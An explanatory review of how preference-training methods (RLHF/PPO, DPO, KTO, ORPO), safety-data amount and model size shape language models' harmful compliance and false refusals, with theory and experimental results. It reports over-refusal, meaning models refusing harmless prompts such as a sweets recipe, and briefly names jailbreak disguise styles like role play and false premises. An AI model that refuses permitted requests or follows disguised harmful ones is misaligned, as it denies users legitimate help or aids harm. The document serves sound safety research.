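# How preference-training method and the amount of safety data shape language models' responses to risky prompts

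## Risky prompts, training methods and the three candidate explanations

Companies that turn large language models into chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and to answer the rest. Models differ widely in which requests they decline, and researchers disagree about why.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1-7B for arguments that pregnant women should hand their decisions over to their partners. (8B and 7B are the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in billions.) Llama refused, while the DeepSeek model wrote an organised list of benefits. One prompt could be a fluke, but the models also differed across a whole test set, OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.30% of the harmful prompts and refused 11.12% of the harmless ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B,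 the rates were 29.71% and 0.26%.

The two models are nearly the same size, so size can hardly explain this gap. The remaining possible explanations are the training method, the data and the starting point, and the two companies' training pipelines differ in more than one of these.

### Kinds of risky prompt

The term *risky prompt* covers several different kinds of prompt. An openly harmful prompt asks directly for harmful help, such as writing a scam email. A disguised harmful prompt asks for the same help in another form, such as a short story scene that includes the scam email. Researchers call a prompt a *jailbreak prompt* when its disguise may lead a model to comply with something it has learned to refuse. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its models, annotators wrote prompts in many such styles, including role play, misspelling,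 metaphor and false premises.

Other prompts look harmful but are not. Touvron and colleagues collected 210 of these, which they call borderline. Their example is a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 for *XSTest*, in ten types. Some use a word with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), some use a figure of speech (killing time at the airport), and others involve a harmless target, such as a video game or a well-known historical event. They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, mostly by changing the harmless wording as little as possible. The prompts in such a pair use nearly the same words but call for opposite responses, so a model that reacts only to alarming words will get one of them wrong.

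The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) adds a "dual-use" class for prompts that look legitimate but whose answers could do harm if they give enough practical detail. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 answers such a prompt in full, then flatly refuses a rewording that asks for exactly the same information.

### Two error rates

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful prompts to which a model responds with the harmful help. Many papers call it the attack success rate or the false acceptance rate, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses a closely related measure called the violation rate. The *false refusal rate*, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

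A bad model can look excellent on either number alone. Suppose five models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and either fully answer or refuse each one.

| Invented model | Harmful prompts answered (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) | Total refusals (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| B: answers everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C: refuses on a coin toss | 50 | 50 | 100 |
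| D: refuses at alarming words | 5 | 30 | 125 |
| E: reads more carefully | 5 | 4 | 99 |

Model A gets a perfect score if we count only harmful prompts, and D ties with E. B scores best if we count only harmless ones. The total number of refusals is an even worse measure, because it doesn't distinguish C, which refuses at random, from E, which reads prompts carefully. Real models can be just as hard to judge from one number. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, Airavata-7B, a model built for India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

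The table also separates two quantities that people often conflate when they call a model "cautious": how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how readily it refuses prompts of any kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow this distinction from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise. Models A, B and C are equally unable to tell the prompts apart and differ only in how readily they refuse. E tells them apart better than D does. A change in training that lowers harmful compliance might have made the model better at telling prompts apart or readier to refuse, and only the two error rates together can show which.

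Developers now tend to report both how a model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the previous model in both respects. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 were more mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than the company's other recent models.

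Some replies do not fit either box of the table, so Al Hasan and Biswas use three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A model that answers a harmful prompt with general safety advice has neither refused nor done harm, so the harmful compliance rate cannot be found by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%. OpenAI now trains models to give such replies, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. A model may also refuse a harmless prompt and then answer it anyway. Röttger and colleagues count these partial refusals separately. They found that an early set-up of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Touvron and colleagues do not count refusals that only state a limitation, such as being unable to join a video call. Because of these differences in definition, two papers can report different false refusal rates even for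 models trained in the same way.

### How training teaches a model to refuse

Language models are trained in stages, and Llama 2 is a useful example because Touvron and colleagues describe each stage at length. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, which for Llama 2 contained about two trillion pieces. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

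Next comes *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, in which people write prompts with good answers and the model is trained to imitate the answers. Meta stopped collecting these examples after 27,540. Some of them taught refusal directly. In one, the prompt asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the written answer politely declines and offers constructive feedback.

The next stage is *preference training*, where the methods differ. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and picked one. For safety data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and chose the safer reply. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety combined.

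In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, developers use the pairs only to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They train it to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. The language model then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has long been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. A newer one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). Because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, a penalty keeps the language model from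 moving too far from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model made before this training began.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and makes larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In this basic form, the model writes no new answers during training.

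For example, a preference pair might consist of the Christmas Crack request, a recipe as the preferred answer, and a lecture about drugs as the rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the recipe relative to the lecture and affects other answers only as a side effect. Under RLHF, the reward model learns to score the recipe higher, and the language model then generates its own answers. One might be a recipe with a needless drug warning at the end. No annotator saw that answer, but the reward model will score it, well or badly, and training will act on the score. RLHF can therefore correct habits that appear in none of the pairs, but it can also reinforce the reward model's mistakes on answers outside those pairs.

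RLHF and DPO overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Answers written by the model under training are *on-policy* data; answers from people or other models are *off-policy*. RLHF is on-policy almost by construction. DPO often uses existing pairs of answers from other sources, although Rafailov and colleagues would ideally draw the answers from the reference model, and Song describes iterative versions of DPO that keep generating new answers. A comparison of RLHF with DPO may therefore partly be a comparison of on-policy with off-policy data.

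### Three candidates and two rivals

The three main candidate explanations for why models differ on risky prompts are the preference-training method, the amount of safety data and the size of the model. Each could be false, and each implies what should happen if only that factor changed.

One explanation is that the training method shapes how a model responds to risky prompts. To test this, researchers can train two copies of a model from the same starting point and on the same preference pairs, one with RLHF and the other with DPO. If method matters, the copies should differ in harmful compliance, false refusal or both, by more than chance variation between two runs of the same method. If they differ no more than that, the explanation fails, even if commercial models that use the two methods appear to differ.

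The claim about amount is that more safety examples make a model comply less with harmful prompts. A test of this claim would vary only the number of safety examples, keeping the method, the model and the kind of example fixed. Harmful compliance should fall as the number rises. False refusals may also rise, in which case the extra data may only have made the model more likely to refuse in general. "Amount" can mean either the number of safety examples or their share of the whole training mix. Touvron and colleagues held helpfulness data at roughly 900,000 examples and raised safety data from none to roughly 100,000, so the number and the share (up to about a tenth) rose together. Replacing helpfulness examples with safety examples would be a different experiment, because the model would also get less helpfulness training.

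Model size is the hardest of the three to vary on its own. Testing whether the number of parameters itself changes how a model responds requires models of several sizes with the same pretraining text and the same later training. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A larger model may be better at recognizing that Christmas Crack is food, which would reduce false refusals. It may also be better at following a disguised request that a small model would fail to understand, which would increase harmful compliance on jailbreak prompts. An average over all risky prompts could hide both changes.

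The effect of one of these factors may also depend on the level of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, Meta's Llama 3 team found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. Where there is such an interaction, the benefit of safety data can only be stated for a given model size.

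The content of the safety data is one of two rival explanations that could make all three candidates look stronger than they are. A model trained on a thousand refusals learns something different from one trained on a thousand examples in which half the prompts only look alarming and get helpful answers. The wording of refusals also varies between data sets. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on bare refusal statements with training on the reasons for refusing, using equal numbers of examples. Song argues more generally that the result depends on the choice of answers and of who or what judges them, as well as on the algorithm. If Song is right, a developer who doubles the safety data by adding better examples may attribute to the amount of data an effect that came from its quality.

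The other rival explanation is the *starting model*, meaning the model before the training under study, including its pretraining and any earlier tuning. The same preference training can have different effects on different starting models. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), for instance, changing the last stretch of pretraining altered how much refusal a model later lost under DPO. This complicates comparisons between models from different companies, because no two companies begin with the same model.

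### Why released models cannot settle it by themselves

Suppose one developer releases a small model tuned on 5,000 safety examples, and a richer developer releases a model fifty times larger, tuned on 100,000. The larger model complies with fewer harmful prompts. Either its size or its additional safety data could explain the difference. Developers that can afford to train larger models may also spend more on safety work. When two possible causes vary together in this way, the difference can't be attributed to either one, a problem called *confounding*. Testing both models on more prompts would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause. Testing a large model with little safety data, or a small one with a lot, would help separate the two explanations.

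Confounding of this kind occurs even within one company. Meta gave Llama 3 models of different sizes different mixtures of safety data because the smaller ones needed more help. For one part of Llama 2's RLHF, only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers, and the smaller models learned from the best of them, so the models differed in the source of their training answers as well as in size. Meta also moved from PPO in Llama 2 to DPO in Llama 3, but it changed the pretraining and the safety data too, so the change between the generations can't be attributed to the method alone.

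Factors other than training also shape the responses users see. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, also affects responses. The same Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of Röttger and colleagues' harmless prompts with its system prompt and 14% without it.

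One way to isolate the effect of a training method is to train models that differ only in that method. Yuan and colleagues did this to test whether training for safe-completions works better than training for refusals. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking could not answer the question alone, because the two products also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. So they also trained a matched pair of models with the same architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training, changing only the style of safety training. A difference between these two models is therefore evidence about the effect of that style.

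## What the RLHF and DPO objectives predict in theory

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as a more direct way to train the model that RLHF is meant to produce. The derivation holds only under certain conditions, and the choice between the methods can explain why models respond differently to risky prompts only when those conditions fail. The ways they fail suggest where the methods should differ.

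### The objective behind both methods

A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y | x). This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's *tokens*, the word pieces that the model writes one after another. The reference model's probability for the same answer is π₀(y | x). A reward r(x, y) is a number that is higher for better answers.

Both methods need a link between rewards and people's choices. They usually take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If y⁺ and y⁻ are two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ is

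P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing.

RLHF first fits a reward model to the preference pairs. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

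average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and over answers the language model itself generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the same answers. It is zero when the model matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

### Deriving DPO

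The objective has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had already worked out. For a given reward r, the best possible model is

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

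Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ πᵣ) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals πᵣ, so πᵣ maximizes the objective.

The best model shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. Suppose the only two possible answers are to refuse or to comply, and the reference model refuses 20% of the time. If the refusal's reward is higher by 2 and β is 1, the odds of refusing rise from 1:4 to about 1.8:1, which is a refusal rate of 65%. If β is 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weaker, and the refusal rate rises to 93%.

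Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because it covers every text the model could write. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error, with an algorithm such as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

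loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β log( π / π₀ ), which is called the *implicit reward*. The difference inside σ is the *margin*. Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so the margin is initially 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

None of these formulas has a term for harm. Both methods train the model towards whichever answer was preferred in each pair, whether that is a refusal or a recipe for Christmas Crack, a kind of toffee. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect one method to produce more cautious models than the other in general.

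### When the two methods should agree

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO do equally well under ideal conditions. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the language model can represent the best solution. They also assume that there are unlimited pairs of answers drawn from the reference model, and that both kinds of training reach their exact optimum.

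Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the optimum that RLHF and DPO share in terms of α, the proportion of raters who prefer y⁺ to y⁻. Both methods should multiply the reference model's odds of y⁺ against y⁻ by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). If y⁺ is a refusal that 90% of raters prefer and β is 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

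Shi and colleagues also analyse cases where the conditions fail. If the language model can't represent the best solution but the reward model is good, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Generating fresh answers for DPO during training does not always remove this advantage. If only the reward model is weak, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't rely on that model. When both are weak, either method can do better. The team checked these cases by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of answers labelled for safety. RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. A separate harmlessness model scored the answers, so the results measure reward, not refusal rates.

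RLHF can also outperform DPO when preference data are scarce. Its reward model only has to score finished answers, while a language model must account for everything that could follow each token it chooses. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. The reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of pairs, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 69 / n against 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, but when they trained on 1,000 to 9,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, separate reward learning also gained an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. If this holds for larger models, RLHF's advantage should be largest when safety pairs are scarce.

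### Answers that appear in none of the pairs

The DPO loss includes only the two answers in each pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with an example of three possible answers. In a safety setting, these could be a refusal, a harmful answer and a third answer that is missing from the data. The data contain one pair, in which the refusal is preferred to the harmful answer.

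| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One model that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The model that PPO reaches | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives the refusal and the harmful answer the same probability, so its terms cancel. If the trained model gives the refusal probability a and the harmful answer probability b, the loss is log( 1 + (b/a)^β ). The loss is zero when b is zero, for any a above zero. If a is only 0.1, the remaining 0.9 can therefore go to the unseen answer without affecting the loss. That answer could be sensible safety advice, nonsense or the same harmful help in different words.

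PPO can't reach the middle row, because its solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities and the unseen answer's probability starts at zero. Xu and colleagues use this example to complete their proof that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, but some models that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. The first part follows from the derivation above. If a reward model fits the pairs as well as possible, the best language model for that reward has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, so the DPO loss is also as low as possible. DPO can therefore also arrive at any solution in which PPO exploits a flaw in the reward model.

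The theorem assumes that both methods use the same pairs, reference model and β, that the reward model fits the pairs perfectly, that PPO finds the exact optimum, and that the language model can represent it. The word "proper" also depends on the zero in the first row of the table. Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so any trained model is the exact RLHF optimum for *some* reward function, as the analysis by Rafailov and colleagues implies. A model that minimises the DPO loss corresponds to a reward function that fits the pairs equally well, so the two sets coincide.

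Suppose the reference model in the example instead gives the unseen answer a probability of 0.02 and the other two answers 0.49 each, with β at 0.1. If the reward model scores the unseen answer one point above the refusal, RLHF's optimum gives the unseen answer a probability of about 99.9%. If the score is one point below the refusal's, that probability is about two in a million. The remaining difference between the methods is that the unseen answer's probability depends on the reward model's score under RLHF and on side effects of training under DPO, neither of which is determined by the preference pairs.

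RLHF applies its drift penalty directly to the answers that the model samples, a safeguard that basic DPO lacks. Xu and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts, eight answers and small neural networks. The reward model and DPO both overrated some answers that were absent from the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one of these answers from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's drift penalty kept such answers rare.

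DPO can make a model refuse less often even when it is used to teach refusal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe prompts, but for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Google's Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a simpler case, where the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The loss fell as intended, but probability shifted to a compliant answer that wasn't in the pair. These results are for DPO alone, so they don't show how RLHF would have done with the same pairs.

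### A low loss with the harmful answer still ahead

DPO can also leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one in the same pair. The margin measures how much the model's relative preference between the two responses has changed from the reference model's, and the reference model may have strongly favored the rejected response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.1 and a refusal starts 30 log-units less probable than a harmful answer. (A log-unit is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of the probability, or a factor of about 2.7 in the probability.) Training then proceeds as follows.

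| Log-units moved towards the refusal | Margin | Loss | Likelier answer | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | harmful, by 30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.31 | harmful, by 20 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.13 | harmful, by 10 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.05 | neither | 0.05 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.02 | refusal, by 10 | 0.02 |

After a move of 10 log-units, the harmful answer is still 20 log-units ahead of the refusal, which makes it almost 500 million times as probable. Even so, the loss has more than halved, and pair accuracy is 100% because the usual measure checks only whether the margin is positive. Chen and colleagues prove that if the preferred answer starts c log-units behind, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss has fallen to −log σ(βc), which is about 0.05 here.

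*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this size for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of general preference pairs. The starting gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69 log-units, while the estimated rewards justified an average shift of only 0.20. For 45.5% of the pairs, even the ideal RLHF solution would not have ranked the preferred answer first. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the model did best on held-out data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

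This problem also applies to RLHF, whose optimum moves each pair by only the reward gap divided by β. With a reward gap of 1, RLHF would also move the pair in the example by 10 units, leaving the harmful answer 20 ahead. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with either method rank pairs poorly. On one set of pairs, after adjusting for length, Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained with RLHF, ranked 53% correctly, and two models trained with DPO ranked 53% and 54% correctly.

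Yang and colleagues argue that the methods differ in principle, because they pursue the same goal only if the ideal RLHF solution already favours the preferred answer in every pair. Otherwise the RLHF optimum is a compromise, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The difference seems to depend on how many labels each pair has. If 27% of raters choose the harmful answer, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.0, the same margin at which RLHF would stop. With a single label per pair, the best margin is infinite, but the loss for a reward model fitted to the same labels would also favour an ever wider gap. The contrast is therefore between DPO on limited labels and RLHF with the true reward, which no developer has.

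Such gaps are also a limited guide to behaviour because they compare only two particular texts. Any one long answer is very improbable word for word, even for a model that always complies. The harmful compliance rate depends on the combined probability of all harmful answers, which a model can raise or lower without changing which text in a given pair ranks higher.

### Why DPO's push towards refusal fades

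DPO scales each update by β and by a weight of σ(−margin), shown in the last column of the table. The weight starts at 0.50 and shrinks as the margin grows. When the refusal has gained 30 units and has only just become as likely as the competing response, the weight has fallen to a tenth of its starting value.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is a poor way to teach refusal. A developer wants the model to be almost certain to refuse harmful requests, but DPO's training signal weakens once the refusal has gained enough probability relative to the harmful answer. Much of that relative gain may also come from making the harmful answer less likely rather than making the refusal likely. They also argue that an update meant to help the refusal can raise the scores of answers outside the pair, which no term in the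 loss directly penalises. Their alternative keeps the training signal towards the safe answer at full strength throughout and uses a separate term to make the harmful answer less likely.

DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its preferred and rejected answers grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. A push towards refusal that never weakens might also spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Zhao and colleagues add ordinary helpful examples to their training to protect the model's usefulness. RLHF also stops pushing when the gain in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for drifting from the original model. But under RLHF, harmful answers that the model still writes keep receiving low scores, whereas in basic DPO a pair can have a large margin while the model still answers the same prompt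 harmfully in other words.

### The first few tokens

Refusals and harmful answers usually differ from the first few words, and a model will probably continue as it began, whether it opened with an apology or with a heading for a set of instructions. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer with equal weight. It can therefore widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers by making the two-hundredth token of a harmful answer less likely, which does little to stop the model from starting that answer.

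*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how early in an answer its quality is determined. The researchers cut 1,000 pairs of answers at various points, had models complete the fragments and scored the results. The score gap between completions of preferred and rejected answers appeared early, then grew more and more slowly. The paper's proposed method, POET, cuts both answers in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. If a 20-token refusal is paired with a 300-token harmful answer, only the first 20 tokens of each count, so the whole margin between the two answers has to come from those tokens.

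The team trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and gave them harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set, with another model, Llama Guard 3, judging the answers. Compared with ordinary DPO, POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. Each comparison used the same method and source of pairs, so a detail of how developers prepare the pairs can change DPO's results by almost 37 percentage points. However, the test contained only harmful prompts, so part of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to refuse anything.

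Xiao and colleagues also prove that training on equal-length fragments leads to the same ideal model as training on whole answers, but only with a term for how well each fragment is expected to continue. That term is unavailable in practice, so POET assumes that the better answer still looks better after both answers are cut to the same length. In their tests on general pairs, this held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases. It should hold less often when the difference comes late. For example, two answers to a dual-use question might open with the same general explanation before the longer one adds dangerous practical detail, which POET would cut off.

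### What to expect from experiments

DPO's results should depend heavily on whether its preference pairs cover what the model would say. DPO should do well when the rejected answers resemble the model's own harmful answers and the preferred ones are refusals the model might plausibly write. It should do worse when the pairs come from very different models, or when both answers in a pair are refusals. To reduce the mismatch between the pairs and the model when the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. Xu and colleagues later found that a similar step made DPO safer on real safety data. Regularly collecting new pairs from the model under training should also narrow the gap with RLHF, though Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the gap won't always close.

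RLHF should depend less than DPO on the exact answers in the preference pairs and more on the reward model and the prompts. PPO can train on prompts that have no labelled answers, so developers can add many more kinds of risky prompt with little extra work. This helps only if the reward model scores the resulting answers accurately. A reward model that gives every refusal a high score would teach the language model to refuse even harmless requests, such as requests for sweets, and each additional borderline prompt would reinforce this behaviour. DPO should therefore perform better than RLHF when the reward model is poor.

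A fair comparison of RLHF and DPO therefore has to report where the preference pairs came from, how good the reward model was and which prompts each method used. It would be consistent with the theory for RLHF to do better when it has a strong reward model, and for DPO to do better when its pairs come from the model being trained.

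## Experiments that compare training methods on the same data

Several research groups have trained copies of one model with different methods and then counted the harmful answers and the refusals. However, no two methods use the same data in quite the same way. DPO learns from both answers in each pair, imitation learns from only the good one, and PPO learns mainly from answers that the model writes itself. The results depend a good deal on which kind of training data the researchers held fixed.

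### PPO and DPO on one set of safety pairs

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons, each labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. They merged the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. Both methods started from a Llama-2-7B model trained by imitation on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. The PPO model answered 99.5% of test prompts safely, compared with 55.4% for the plain DPO model. The team then improved DPO's training data step by step.

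| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Plain DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, starting model first tuned on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
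| DPO on fresh pairs, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The scoring models used for both columns played no part in the training. On the helpfulness scale, zero is set at the score of Beaver, the model that SafeRLHF's developers released.

A model trained on Alpaca would rarely write the kind of answer found in SafeRLHF, so the team first trained it to imitate SafeRLHF's safe answers and used the result as DPO's new starting and reference model. This added 16.4 points. Next they dropped the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, because DPO may make the preferred answer more likely even though it is only the less harmful of the two. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe added another 15 points.

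These repairs account for about 40 points of the 44-point gap between plain DPO and PPO, and training on newly generated pairs closed the rest. The team had the model write new answers, labelled them with a learned reward model, trained on the labels with DPO, and repeated the cycle. The safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round.

Differences in data therefore explain nearly all of the apparent gap between the methods. PPO itself explains some of it, because it reached 99.5% even from the mismatched starting model, and tolerance of poor data is a property of the method. The theory also predicts this difference. But DPO on fresh pairs uses RLHF's reward model and, like RLHF, trains on the model's own answers. The two then differ mainly in their algorithms, which made almost no difference to safety.

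Removing pairs with two safe answers from the DPO training data may have made the model less helpful, because under Xu and colleagues' merging rule only those pairs train the model to be helpful. The helpfulness score fell from +2.46 to −2.86 when they were removed, and training on fresh pairs did not restore it. PPO produced a model that was both safe and helpful, and it did better still from the retuned starting model, with 99.6% safe answers and a helpfulness score of +4.47. The study did not measure false refusals, so DPO's low helpfulness scores could reflect needless refusals or weaker answers.

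The paper also reports results for the older Llama-1-7B, where DPO reached 93.1% and PPO 98.6%. This DPO figure probably comes from training on filtered pairs, because the Llama-2 DPO figure in the same final comparison, 95.8%, does. If so, the Llama-1 results don't show that the gap between the methods was smaller before filtering.

The team also modified PPO by normalising its training signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained model. On a set of introductory coding problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts before PPO, 18.0% after PPO without these changes and 44.4% after PPO with them. The changes made little difference on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Still, a researcher who ran PPO with poor settings could easily conclude that DPO is the better method.

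### Four preference methods from one starting point

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, ran a broader comparison and found DPO slightly ahead of PPO on most of their harmful prompts. They started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's first-generation model, after imitation training on general instructions without safety data. They then trained copies on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Every safety pair contained one safe answer and one unsafe answer, so the training set had none of the same-label pairs that hurt DPO in the earlier experiment.

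Besides PPO and DPO, the team tried two methods related to DPO. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. *Odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the preferred answer while lowering the odds of the rejected one. It doesn't need a reference model.

The table gives harmful compliance on held-out harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two sets of harmful prompts from outside the training data, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The last column gives false refusals on three sets of ordinary instructions. The models generated all the answers at a low-randomness setting.

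| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% | 1.4%, 0.9%, 0.0% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 1.4%, 2.2%, 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 1.5%, 0.8%, 0.0% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 1.5%, 1.2%, 0.4% |

DPO has the lowest harmful compliance on PKU-SafeRLHF (about 47 harmful answers, against about 150 for PPO) and BeaverTails (about 88 against about 126). PPO has the lowest on DataAdvisor (about 4, against about 26 for DPO). When the models answered with more randomness, PPO's lead on DataAdvisor almost vanished (2.0% against 2.4% for DPO), while DPO kept its lead on the other two sets.

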